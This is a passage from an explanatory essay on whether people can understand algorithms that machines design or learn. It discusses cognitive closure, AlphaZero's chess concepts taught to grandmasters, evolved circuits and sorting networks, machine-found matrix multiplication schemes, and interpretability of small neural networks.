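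So the strong claim is probably false for some algorithms, given only the time that people have. These cases are unusual because somebody has to hide the workings on purpose, and there is no evidence that ordinary search or training hides them by accident.

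## Could a machine's algorithm rest on concepts no human can form?

Limits on memory, attention and lifespan are matters of quantity, and paper, computers and extra time can make up for at least some of them. But people might also fail to understand an algorithm because the explanation requires a concept that the human mind can't form. More time and paper wouldn't help with that, just as they wouldn't help a dog understand prime numbers.

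### Cognitive closure

In 1989, the philosopher Colin McGinn called this condition cognitive closure. A kind of mind is closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can't enable it to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys may be able to grasp things that rats can't, and humans things that monkeys can't. His main example of closure in humans is how the brain produces consciousness. He thinks the answer is natural, so he would reject Deutsch's charge that anything beyond human explanation must be supernatural.

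The philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983) had already defended a similar view, which he called epistemic boundedness: the mind's own makeup limits the problems people can solve, and so what they can know. Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, sets out Fodor's argument roughly as follows:

1. The human mind has a built-in structure. Things without one, such as bricks, don't learn at all.
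2. A mind's structure limits the thoughts it can have.
3. A mind with limited thoughts must miss some important truths about the world.
4. So humans must miss some important truths about the world.

Even if this argument works, it doesn't show which truths we miss, or whether any are about algorithms. McGinn made the more specific conjecture that people understand things by breaking them into basic parts and finding the laws by which the parts combine, as with words and grammar, and that consciousness doesn't divide up this way.

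But an algorithm does, so McGinn's reason for pessimism about consciousness, if anything, supports optimism about algorithms. The difficulty may come from outside the algorithm. A program that predicts storms works partly because of how storms behave, and the relevant facts about storms may not divide into parts we can understand.

*Epistemic boundedness* (1993) points out that a mind can have limits other than missing concepts. For example, someone might have every concept they need but never think of the right hypothesis. With unlimited time, they could find it by writing out every possible text. That wouldn't help someone who lacked a necessary concept, because they wouldn't recognise the explanation when they reached it.

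### What the comparison with animals assumes

We know that dogs lack the concept of a prime number because we have it. Nobody can identify a concept that humans lack in this way, so the comparison with animals works only if humans have the same kind of limits as other species.

*The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) suggests that humans may not be limited in the way other animals are. Other animals may be like an adding machine, which has fixed limits, while humans may be like a universal computer, even though the two kinds of machine have a common ancestry. This is only a possibility, and it faces the same objection as the idea that the brain is a universal learner.

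The comparison is also between an unaided animal and an educated person. Boudry and his co-authors imagine alien scientists visiting the Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens might have concluded that human brains, which evolved among slow, medium-sized objects, could never understand curved space-time. Physicists now understand it, though human biology has hardly changed since then. So judging people only by what they can do without tools may badly underestimate them. Still, biology must account for part of the difference between people and dogs, because dogs that grow up among books don't learn to read.

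### Vlerick's two replies

Vlerick accepts that the mind's structure limits its thoughts, but he denies that the mind must therefore miss some truths. A mind that can't represent something in one way may be able to represent it in another. His example is two creatures that locate points in space differently, which a chessboard can illustrate. One creature identifies a square by its column and row. The other divides the board into quarters and picks one, then repeats this twice within the chosen quarter, which leaves one of the 64 squares. Both methods are equally precise, even if neither creature could ever learn the other's.

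The two methods aren't equally useful for every purpose, though. To move one column to the right, the first creature adds one to the column number, but the second creature, if it starts in the fourth column, has to change all three of its choices. Similarly, an accurate description of an algorithm in human terms might make the effects of a change very hard to predict. Vlerick shows that closure doesn't follow from a limited mind, but he doesn't show that a usable human description always exists. He accepts that some things may be beyond us.

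His other reply is that we should judge people by what they can do with tools. McGinn had compared the mind's weak points to our inability to fly, and Vlerick answers that we fly in aeroplanes. Vlerick also rejects an objection McGinn could make, that tools add speed and memory but not new kinds of thought, because mathematics and instruments have changed how people think. Kant argued that people could conceive of space and time only as absolute, and Einstein later replaced that conception.

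Some tools let a person detect a property without understanding it. Vlerick discusses a colour-blind man who learns which things are red by asking his wife. He can sort them correctly but has to ask again about each new object. Someone whose instrument showed when a neural network was using an unfamiliar concept would be in much the same position.

### Having a theory and having a feel for it

Boudry and colleagues distinguish two abilities that arguments for closure often treat as one. Representational access is the ability to form an accurate theory of something, and imaginative understanding is the ability to grasp that theory intuitively.

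Their example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Nobody can picture one as easily as a cube, but we can work out its properties. A tesseract can be made from two cubes by joining each corner of one to the matching corner of the other. Each cube has 8 corners and 12 edges, so the tesseract has 16 corners and 12 + 12 + 8 = 32 edges. The same rule gives the five-dimensional version 32 corners and 80 edges.

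Someone who can do this knows why the numbers come out as they do and can predict what another dimension would change. For an algorithm, that counts as understanding, even without an intuitive feel for it. So we may be able to understand an algorithm even if it always seems strange to us. But having its complete code doesn't amount to representational access if nobody has a theory of why it works.

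Imaginative understanding can also improve. Quantum mechanics makes extremely accurate predictions, though the physicist Richard Feynman said that nobody understands it. Boudry and his co-authors report that students must at first trust the mathematics, but experts can often sense that an answer is wrong before doing the full calculation. Metaphors help, and people can build new ones on old ones. Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to the solar system, which Newton had explained by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountain.

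They argue that people can keep combining metaphors, mathematics, instruments, computers and other people's minds without any known limit. That doesn't mean the combinations can reach everything. For example, we can add even numbers in endlessly many ways and never get an odd one.

Boudry and his co-authors argue that anyone who says something will always be a mystery must show that no possible combination of tools, including future ones, could bring us closer to a solution. This is a fair demand of McGinn, who said that humans would never solve the problem of consciousness. But, as with Deutsch's argument, people can doubt the strong claim about algorithms without proving that a barrier exists.

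They concede that people may never fully understand some theories. They expect the limit to feel like a swamp, in which each step takes more effort, rather than a wall. That difference would matter if people had unlimited time, but a researcher with forty years to work may still run out of time before understanding a hard enough theory.

### Could machines understand physics in ways we can't?

The physicist Matthew Schwartz is more pessimistic. Schwartz (2022), in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, describes neural networks that identify top quarks, which are unstable, from the particles they decay into. The networks do this much better than methods that physicists designed using their knowledge of the decay. Physicists can extract a few meaningful measurements from a network, but the network always does better than those measurements alone. Schwartz expects this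 gap to grow. He thinks that machines may use concepts more powerful than symmetry, one of the central ideas in physics, and that these concepts "may never be understandable to human beings".

The gap could exist even if humans can form every concept the network uses. Suppose a few measurements identify 90% of the particles correctly and the network identifies 93%. The extra 3 percentage points might come from a thousand weak clues, each of which a physicist could understand. The difficulty would then be the number of clues, like the difficulties that limited memory causes.

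Schwartz also compares the number of adjustable values in language models with the number of connections in brains, and predicts that the models will overtake us by the end of the decade. But size is a poor guide to which concepts a mind can form, since elephants don't learn calculus despite having about three times as many neurons as people.

Mario Krenn and colleagues proposed that a machine that understands something should be able to pass its understanding on to a person. Schwartz replies that we can't teach calculus to a cat, so we shouldn't expect machines to explain everything to us. He is right that a failure to teach doesn't prove a lack of understanding. Experiments can partly answer whether some machine concepts are beyond people in the same way, and researchers have begun to test this with chess.

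### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which judges positions, with a search through possible moves. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reported in 2022 that many human chess concepts could be recovered from the network, although the network had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that humans didn't already have.

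Schut and colleagues started with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, preferred different moves. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that it rejected. The network turns every position into a long list of numbers. They looked for a set of weights for these numbers, as few as possible, that gave the chosen line a weighted total at least as high as the rejected lines at every stage, and they treated each such set as a concept. For plans that avoid something, they required a lower total instead.

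Suppose the list had only two numbers, and the chosen line gave (2, 5) and a rejected line gave (4, 2). The concept could be "more of the second number" or "less of the first". A second rejected line that gave (1, 3) would rule out "less of the first". Schut and colleagues therefore used many rejected lines for each concept.

They then tested whether each concept could be taught. They found other positions that fitted the concept and chose as the student an early version of AlphaZero that picked the final version's move in fewer than a fifth of them. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. Students learned much faster from these positions than from random ones. This screening removed 97.6% of the concepts.

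To screen for novelty, Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. At one late stage of the network's calculation, AlphaZero's positions varied in 8,269 independent directions and the human positions in 7,857. The researchers kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's directions than from an equal number of human ones. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2% of the original set passed both tests. A concept that grandmasters knew could still pass the novelty test if it rarely came up in their games.

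Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried to solve four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Unlike a best move taken from an endgame database, AlphaZero's move isn't certain to be the best. The scores are anonymous.

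| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the players solved 25% of the puzzles before and 47% after. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three, and got worse on two. If improvements and declines were equally likely, eight or more of the ten changes would be improvements about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and note that the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. Comparing them with players who studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles could have tested this, but the researchers made that comparison only with the student networks.

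The players' comments are better evidence of understanding than the scores. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and then retreated it to the same square. The weakness made a later queen sacrifice work. After seeing the line, the grandmaster explained why provoking the pawn was clever. That player's score on the concept rose from zero to two out of four.

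Other attempts to learn were less successful. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes a grandmaster who matched AlphaZero's move in a first-round puzzle but later rejected its move in a new puzzle on the same concept, which involved giving up material for space. Players also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another.

The study shows that people can probably learn some concepts from a machine, but it can't show that they could learn all of them, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that another network had already learned from examples. If AlphaZero uses concepts that no other network can learn this way, Schut and colleagues would have screened them out before any human saw them. They also looked only for concepts that a simple weighted total can express.

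Schut and colleagues removed 97.6% of their candidate concepts, but that figure doesn't measure how many concepts are closed to humans. Many of the candidates may have been familiar ideas or have applied to only one position. A person may also be able to learn some concepts that a student network can't, or the reverse. To test whether people can learn the rejected concepts, researchers could show players some of them and allow much more time. Schut and colleagues also suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies, to learn why it didn't choose them.

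## What happened when people studied algorithms found by machine search?

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves saw only a selection of its ideas. In other cases, people could study the whole design for as long as they liked. Some of them explained part of a design and used that explanation to improve it, while others improved a design they couldn't explain.

### Hillis's sorting networks

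In *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure* (1990), the computer designer Danny Hillis describes breeding sorting networks for 16 items on a machine with 65,536 processors. Each candidate was a sequence of 60 to 120 steps. In every generation, his program tried the candidates on sample lists, discarded the worse half, spliced the survivors together and made a few random changes. The best network it found this way had 65 steps, compared with 60 in the best human design, from 1969.

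Hillis then bred the sample lists too, scoring them by how often the networks failed to sort them. Lists that every network could sort died out, and when a flawed network became common, lists that exposed the flaw soon appeared. This produced a network with 61 steps.

In a Web of Stories interview recorded in 2016, *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, Hillis recalled evolving programs that sorted numbers much more efficiently than any he could write. He could see every line of code, but "I couldn't explain how they worked". He may have meant programs other than the 61-step network, which was still one step longer than the human record. He added that people understand things by turning them into stories of cause and effect, and that some programs may have no story simple enough to tell.

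We can explain part of a network like Hillis's, though. He started every candidate with the same 32 steps, because most of the best networks then known began with them. In the 60-step human design, these steps compare places next to each other, then two apart, then four apart, then eight apart. As in a knockout tournament, the smallest item wins four comparisons in a row and ends up first. The largest loses four and ends up last.

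These 32 steps also make the rest much easier to check. They turn the 65,536 possible lists of 16 zeros and ones into only 168 different lists. If the 61-step network kept these steps, a person could test its other 29 steps on those 168 lists by hand in less than an hour and a half, at one step a second. The test would show whether the network sorts, but not why those 29 steps are enough.

Hillis improved the result by changing the search, and he doesn't report editing the network himself. To change the search, he had to understand why the first one had stalled, but not how any network worked.

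### Thompson's tone detector

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex describes using simulated evolution to design an electronic circuit. The circuit had to tell a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000. Thompson used a chip whose components and wiring a computer can rearrange, and let the search use a 100-cell corner of it. In a summary with the same title, McDaniel reports that each generation had 50 designs, each written as 1,800 bits, with an average of 2.7 random changes per design.

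The computer loaded every design onto a real chip, sent it the two tones, and scored the output. Engineers normally use such chips for digital circuits, in which a clock keeps the parts synchronized. Thompson supplied no clock and placed no restrictions on the design. The final circuit distinguished the tones almost perfectly, with far fewer components than a conventional design would need.

Thompson and a colleague later tried to find out how the circuit worked. They forced cells to give a constant output, one group after another, to see which ones mattered. Most didn't, but the circuit's output became less reliable when they did this to a few cells that had no connection to the rest of it.

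The input signal alternates between high and low. Each high period lasts 500 millionths of a second for the low tone and 50 millionths for the high tone. The researchers found that almost as soon as the signal goes high, the whole circuit settles into a fixed state and stays there until the signal drops. The output then becomes correct within 200 billionths of a second. So the output depends on how long the signal was high, although nothing in the circuit appears to have been active during that time.

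The researchers looked for hidden activity in the power consumption and the internal signals, and built a special detector on the chip, but found none. A simulation of the circuit didn't work, and neither did a copy made from separate chips. They then went back through the record of the search to the first ancestor that responded to pitch. After each high period, its output oscillated at one of two speeds, depending on how long the period had lasted.

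This helped them explain most of the final circuit. One part begins to oscillate when the signal drops, in a way that depends slightly on how long the signal was high, and the other parts turn this difference into a steady output. The unconnected cells lie along the paths of signals whose timing is critical, and they affect the delays. But the researchers never found out what stores the length of the high period. They guessed that electric charge slowly builds up or leaks away somewhere in the chip.

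The researchers did learn enough to judge whether such a strange circuit might work for months and then fail. Trouble is unlikely to build up slowly, because every high period returns the circuit to the same state.

But the design worked less well on another chip of the same type, and the pitches it separated changed with the temperature. The 1,800 bits are therefore an incomplete set of instructions. A person who followed them with pencil and paper, treating each cell as the standard digital component, would get the wrong result, just as the simulation did. The argument from universal machines applies to this circuit only once somebody has added the chip's relevant physical behavior to the instructions.

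The manufacturer later stopped making the chip. If nobody ever explains the last part of the circuit, it may be because people lack the old hardware and the interest, not because the circuit is beyond human understanding.

### Two bishops against a knight

In the early 1980s, Ken Thompson of Bell Labs (not the designer of the circuit) used a computer to solve the chess ending in which White has a king and two bishops and Black has a king and a knight. His program worked backwards. It marked every position that White had already won, then every position from which White could move to a marked one, then every position in which all of Black's moves led to a marked one, and so on. The finished database gives the number of moves to a win. A program that looks up every possible move and chooses the quickest win plays perfectly, but it contains no explanation of why any move is good.

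The database showed that White wins even against an arrangement of king and knight that chess books had said would let Black hold out. A. J. Roycroft, an expert on endings who edited the magazine *EG*, studied the database at length, and researchers then tested how well he could play. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, report that he could not master the whole ending but achieved "at least partial mastery". He divided one of the longest wins into five phases, and his magazine began publishing descriptions of how to win.

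The database contained more than 120 million positions but no reasoning, so any explanation had to come from patterns that Roycroft noticed himself.

Donald Michie, who also proposed the "human window", had suspected that this ending was an "ultra-complex" domain, in which experts cannot form adequate concepts. After Roycroft's partial success, his team moved on to queen against two bishops, an ending they considered even harder. They sent 13 grandmasters a winning line of 71 moves and asked them to divide it into phases. Only three replied, and all three asked the team not to publish their comments.

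Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the complexity of the problem had awed the grandmasters. But the grandmasters were busy people who had been asked by post to do difficult analysis, and not replying doesn't show that they tried to understand and failed. They also had only one line of play to work from, whereas Roycroft had learned by querying a database for a long time.

Nobody could improve on the database's play, but Michie's team wanted to replace it with rules that people could read. They used CIGOL, a program that proposes new concepts and prompts a person to accept, reject or name them. In one session, the user entered two illegal positions in which the kings stood diagonally next to each other. CIGOL invented a relation that held between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6, and labeled it p39. When prompted for a name, the user typed "adjacent".

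This was a very easy problem, but it shows how people can keep a machine's concepts meaningful by taking part in forming them. When the researchers let CIGOL accept all its own suggestions, it usually adopted some false rules.

### Strassen's seven multiplications

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. To multiply two 2×2 matrices, A and B, we fill a new grid, C, in which every entry is a sum of two products. For example, the entry in row 2 and column 1 is

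c₂₁ = a₂₁b₁₁ + a₂₂b₂₁.

There are four such entries, so the ordinary method takes eight multiplications. In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

- m₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- m₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁
- m₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- m₄ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂
- m₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)
- m₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

We then get the four entries by adding and subtracting these products. The one in row 2 and column 1 is m₂ + m₄. To check it, we multiply out the brackets:

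m₂ + m₄ = a₂₁b₁₁ + a₂₂b₁₁ + a₂₂b₂₁ − a₂₂b₁₁ = a₂₁b₁₁ + a₂₂b₂₁.

The two a₂₂b₁₁ terms cancel, leaving the right answer. A student can check the other three entries in a few minutes, yet mathematicians had multiplied matrices for over a century before anyone found the scheme.

Strassen's scheme never reverses the order of a multiplication, so it still works when the entries are themselves matrices. We can split a large matrix into four blocks, apply the scheme to the blocks, and split each block again. Multiplying two 1,024×1,024 matrices then takes about 282 million multiplications of numbers instead of 1,074 million.

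A person found this scheme, but it raises the same question as a machine's design, because the cancellations show that it works but not why seven products are enough. Mathematicians have since rebuilt it from its symmetries. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) mentions a construction of this kind that extends to n×n matrices and takes n³ − n + 1 multiplications. This gives 7 for 2×2 matrices, but as with sorting networks, the idea that explains the best small design does less well on larger ones, where it needs more multiplications than other known schemes. It takes 25 for 3×3, where people have known how to use 23 since the 1970s, and 61 for 4×4, where Strassen's scheme applied twice takes 49.

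### AlphaTensor and the flip graph

In 2022, Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor turned the search for matrix multiplication schemes into a single-player game. The game starts with a three-dimensional table that records which products the answer needs. Each move subtracts the contribution of one multiplication, and the player tries to reduce every entry to zero in as few moves as possible. A neural network learned the game by practice and found schemes with 47 multiplications for 4×4 matrices, instead of 49, and 96 for 5×5, instead of 98. Both schemes work only in arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0.

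Days later, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer announced a 5×5 scheme with 95 multiplications. They had started from AlphaTensor's scheme and made small changes until one multiplication became unnecessary.

Their basic change, called a flip, is easy to follow. Suppose a scheme uses two products with a common factor, P = xy and Q = xz. We can replace P with R = x(y + z). Since P = R − Q, we write R − Q wherever the scheme used P. The scheme still gives the right answer with the same number of multiplications. But after many flips, two of the products may become the same, and then we can remove one.

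Kauers and Moosbauer developed this into a method of searching by random flips, which they called the flip graph. *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F_2* (2026) describes a series of improvements that followed. For example, Moosbauer and his colleague Michael Poole searched only symmetrical schemes, which rules out some good schemes but makes the search much smaller. They found a scheme for 5×5 matrices that uses 93 multiplications. *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (2026) reports further results from this line of work.

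Kauers and Moosbauer could modify AlphaTensor's 96-multiplication scheme because they knew which changes leave any scheme correct. They didn't need to know why it had 96 multiplications or how it differed from other schemes. So people can sometimes modify a machine's design reliably because they understand the problem it solves, even if they know almost nothing about how the design's parts work together.

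### AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications

AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication scheme doesn't work with ordinary numbers, for which Strassen's 49-multiplication scheme remained the standard. In 2025, AlphaEvolve found a 4×4 scheme with 48 multiplications that uses complex numbers, which include the square root of −1. Language models repeatedly rewrote a search program, and the improved program then found the scheme. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices*, note that somebody had already announced a similar result, though that scheme can't be rewritten without complex numbers.

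Checking the new scheme is harder than checking Strassen's, but it is the same kind of work. It means verifying 4,096 equations, in each of which certain coefficients must add up to 0 or 1. At ten minutes per equation, a person would need about 17 forty-hour weeks, while a computer takes almost no time.

In their 2025 paper, Dumas and his colleagues studied the scheme's symmetries, which are changes of variables that shuffle the 48 products among themselves and leave the scheme as a whole unchanged. They found that applying a group of 32 symmetries to one product generates a family of 16 products, and applying it to another generates the remaining 32. So a person can describe the whole scheme with two products and the symmetries, instead of 48 unrelated formulas.

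They used this to look for a change of variables that would remove the complex numbers from the scheme. Complex numbers add work because multiplying two of them takes at least three ordinary multiplications. Any change that removed them from the two starting products and from four basic symmetries had to remove them everywhere, so they could avoid the laborious work of testing each candidate on all 48 products. They found one that worked, and the resulting scheme uses only fractions and still needs 48 multiplications.

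This meets much of the definition of understanding, since they could predict what a change to the algorithm would do and then make a change that did what they intended. Yet they write that the structural origins of such symmetries "remain unclear". They can't derive the two starting products from a general idea, and their analysis doesn't explain why 48 multiplications are enough. The fractional scheme also has 960 non-zero coefficients, compared with 36 in Strassen's, so a person couldn't keep it in mind.

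Their 2026 paper changes the scheme again. Computers round off numbers, and the rounding errors grow with the size of the matrices. Each time the matrices become four times as wide, one standard limit on the error grows by a factor of about 38 with the earlier fractional scheme, and about 25 with the new version. But the new version needs about a fifth more arithmetic.

To find it, they first looked for the changes of variables that minimise a measure of error growth. They then used what they understood to limit a program's search for a simpler scheme. The program tried random changes, but only of a kind that leaves this measure the same.

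### Thousands of ways to multiply 3×3 matrices

A change of variables can turn Strassen's scheme for multiplying 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications into any other scheme that uses seven, so one explanation covers them all. For 3×3 matrices, the best known number of multiplications is 23, but *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (Perminov, 2026) presents 62,029 schemes that no such change of variables can turn into one another.

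Perminov found the schemes with random flips and with a numerical method that starts from approximate coefficients and gradually improves them. Every product in a scheme combines three small grids of coefficients. To show that two schemes really differ, he counts the independent rows in each grid. A change of variables doesn't affect these counts, so if they differ between two schemes, no change of variables can turn one into the other.

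With so many schemes, an explanation of one may not apply to the rest. A general reason why 23 multiplications are enough would be better, but there may not be one that covers all the schemes. Mathematicians have proved that 23 is the minimum for schemes whose coefficients are whole numbers, but 21 or 22 might still be possible with fractions.

The large collection is useful even without explanations, because people can also improve on a design by picking a better one from a large collection, which requires only a way to compare them. Julian Laderman published the first 3×3 scheme with 23 multiplications in 1976. It used 98 additions, which people later reduced to 62. Others then got down to 55 by starting from different schemes.

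### FunSearch and readable code

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind announced in 2023, uses a language model to evolve short programs, much as AlphaEvolve does. Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues tried it on a mathematical problem that we can describe with the card game Set.

Every card in the game Set has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three possible values. Three cards form a "set" if each feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. A player can lay out at most 20 of the 81 cards without forming a set. With eight features there would be 6,561 cards, and the largest known collection without a set had 496 until FunSearch found one with 512.

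The researchers wrote a fixed part of the program that produced this collection, which goes through the cards in order of priority and keeps each one that doesn't complete a set. FunSearch designed only the function that assigns the priorities, so anyone reading the code knows what the machine-designed part is for.

The researchers also wanted to know how fast the largest collection grows as the number of features increases. FunSearch wrote a program for a related construction, which raised the proven minimum growth per feature from a factor of 2.2180 to 2.2184. When the researchers examined the code and its output, they noticed a symmetry they had not told FunSearch to look for: the construction had 12 positions in four groups of three, and rotating the positions within any group left it unchanged.

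They then restricted FunSearch to constructions with the same kind of symmetry. This let it handle larger cases, and the minimum rose to 2.2202. They had used what they learned from a machine's design to get a better one, much as Dumas and his colleagues did with matrices.

FunSearch also designed rules for packing items of various sizes into bins, and people could describe how the rules worked. A common human-designed rule puts each item in the fullest bin that has room for it. The new rules do this only if the item nearly fills the gap, and otherwise tend to choose a bin that will have more room left. This avoids leaving small gaps that later items are unlikely to fit. Someone who knows this can also predict that the advantage will disappear if many tiny items arrive later, because they can fill the small gaps.

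The experiments on people reading programs showed that readable code isn't always easy to understand. But FunSearch tended to produce short programs, and its language model was trained on code that people wrote for other people. Earlier methods of evolving programs didn't learn from human code. When John Koza examined some of the programs he had evolved, he found that they worked but were messy.

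### A machine-designed learning rule

In 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DiscoRL, a rule for reinforcement learning that a machine had found. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and reward, and the rule determines how to adjust the agent after each experience. People usually write such rules as equations. For example, a rule might have the agent predict its future reward, compare the prediction with what happens, and adjust to reduce the difference.

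In DiscoRL, a neural network replaces the equations. It receives the agent's recent outputs and rewards, and calculates targets for the agent to move towards. The researchers used this network to train many agents on video games, and adjusted the network's weights so that future agents would earn more reward. Agents that used the resulting rule did better on a standard set of 57 Atari games than agents that used the leading human-designed rules. The rule also worked in games that were not used in the search.

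Besides choosing actions, the agents produce two sets of numbers to which the researchers assigned no meaning in advance. Oh and colleagues found that some of these numbers rose before large rewards, and others before the agent became more or less certain of what to do. When the researchers altered later predictions, the targets for earlier ones changed. Rules designed by people also use later predictions to set targets for earlier ones, a method called bootstrapping.

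The researchers recognised a familiar technique inside the rule and found out roughly what some of its signals track. They didn't reduce the rule to equations that a person could use in its place, and someone would have to do that to show that those signals explain its success. They improved the rule without editing it, by letting it develop in 103 environments instead of 57. Hillis's networks also improved when he changed the conditions of the search and let the computer find a better design.

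### What made some designs easier to explain

Size doesn't explain why people understood some of these designs better than others. Hillis's best network is a list of 61 pairs of numbers, and Thompson's circuit takes as many bits as 225 letters of ordinary text. A person could read either in a few minutes. The 48-multiplication scheme has many more parts, but Dumas and his colleagues found more order in it.

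Repetition seems to matter more. The scheme's 48 products come from two of them, and FunSearch's construction treats its four groups alike, so understanding one part helps a person understand many others. Researchers also had the mathematics they needed, because mathematicians had worked out the symmetries of matrix multiplication in the 1970s. If Strassen's contemporaries had received the scheme in 1969, they could have checked it but would have had a much harder time finding its structure.

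How understandable a design was also depended on what people allowed the search to produce. FunSearch had to fill one gap in a program people had written. Thompson deliberately let evolution use any property of the chip, and it used one he couldn't identify. Someone who expects to need an explanation can therefore restrict the search, though this may rule out the best designs.

None of these cases shows that people cannot understand a design. Hillis reported that he couldn't explain his programs, but he didn't say how long he had tried, and nobody else seems to have made a serious attempt. To show that an explanation is impossible, we would need an argument about the design itself, such as the cryptographic arguments about deliberately disguised programs. Michie's team only suspected that two bishops against a knight was beyond human experts, and Roycroft's progress weakened that suspicion.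 But he only partly mastered the endgame, and we can't assume that he would have mastered it fully with more time.

We also can't use these cases to estimate how often people succeed. Researchers are more likely to publish an explanation than a failed attempt at one, which makes machine designs look easier to understand than they are. But a few stories, including Hillis's and Thompson's, became well known because the designs were so mysterious. In most of these cases people also had an exact test of whether a design worked, which many machine-designed algorithms lack. Nobody tries to explain the great majority of designs that searches produce.

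Perminov's collection would allow a fairer test for at least one problem. Researchers could pick 50 of its 62,029 schemes at random, give them to several mathematicians for a fixed time, and count how many the mathematicians could rebuild from a simpler idea.

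## Can trained neural networks be turned into programs people can read?

Anyone with a copy of a trained neural network can look up all its weights and do every multiplication by hand, and still not know what algorithm the network uses. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to find this out, but it has fully succeeded only with small networks.

### Why seeing the weights isn't enough

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, give an example small enough to print. They trained a network to read a list of numbers and output the sum of the last five at each step. When they converted the network into Python, a common programming language, the program had five variables, a to e, which start at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0. At each step, it reads a number x and replaces b with

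b − c − d − e + x + 480.

The other variables have similar rules, and the output is 483 minus the new value of d. The program adds up five numbers, but few readers would guess this from its rules.

The researchers then simplified the network and converted it again. The new program stores the last five numbers in its five variables and adds them up. The first program always gives the same results, but it stores five mixtures of recent numbers, plus some constants that later cancel out.

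Trained networks end up untidy inside because training improves only their output. A great many different internal arrangements would work equally well, and hardly any of them are tidy.

A neuron adds up weighted inputs and applies a simple rule to the total. In larger networks, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes these networks harder to turn into readable programs. Many researchers think that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, which they call superposition. If so, a single weight may contribute to many tasks, and its value means little without the other weights.

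### Adding numbers on a circle

The best-known success is a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained to do addition modulo 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). In this arithmetic, counting returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and eventually got nearly all the others right.

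A person would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if necessary. The network turns each number into a point on a circle instead. The number a goes at the angle 2πka/p, where p is 113 and k says how many times the whole list of numbers winds around the circle. The network then combines the angles for a and b, using two rules from school trigonometry:

- cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y
- sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

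Finally, it gives each possible answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

A cosine reaches its highest value, 1, when the angle is a whole number of turns. Here that happens only for the right answer. For example, if p is 5, k is 1, a is 3 and b is 4, the right answer is 2, and the scores are:

| c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

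With 113 numbers, the best wrong answer scores 0.998 for a single value of k, very close to the right answer's score of 1. The network widens the gap by adding up the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, the right answer would get 5 and no wrong answer would get more than 2.6, because a wrong answer that scores high for one value of k tends to score low for others.

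Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. When they replaced its scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines, its error on new pairs fell to about a fifth of its original value. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the network much worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When they removed everything that the last layer uses as a sine or cosine of the five frequencies, the network did worse than random guessing.

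They could therefore predict what a change to the network would do, as the definition of understanding requires. The account isn't complete, though, because a simple formula with a single frequency describes 433 of the network's 512 neurons well but the other 79 less well.

Knowing the algorithm also helped the researchers understand the training. The network soon got all its training examples right but did badly on other pairs for about 10,000 rounds, then suddenly improved. The researchers went back and measured how well it would have done using only the five frequencies, and found that the circle method had been developing gradually since about round 1,400, before the test results improved.

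### The same task, a different algorithm

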